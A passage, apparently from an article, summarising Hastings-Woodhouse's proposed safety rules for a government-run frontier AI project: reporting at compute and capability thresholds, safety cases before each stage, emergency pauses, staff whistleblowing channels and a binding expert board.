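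Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should run such a project, but proposes rules that would replace some of the lost incentives. Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after each set increase in effective compute, and whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list. One group would measure the risk and another would be responsible for reducing it. Before each new stage, the project would have to make a positive case that continuing was safe, and both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause.

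She would also give staff a formal way to dispute a decision, with a representative to protect their anonymity. Engineers at a private developer can resign and join a rival, or describe their concerns in public. In a single classified project they might not be able to do either, so the government would hear about a suppressed result only if it had given them a safe way to report it.

Finally, a board of technical experts would have binding authority to approve or reject the training of new models, whereas the Pentagon testing office can only advise. Congress would have to pass a law giving the board this authority, and the government would have to find members who understood frontier models but had no stake in the companies building them.
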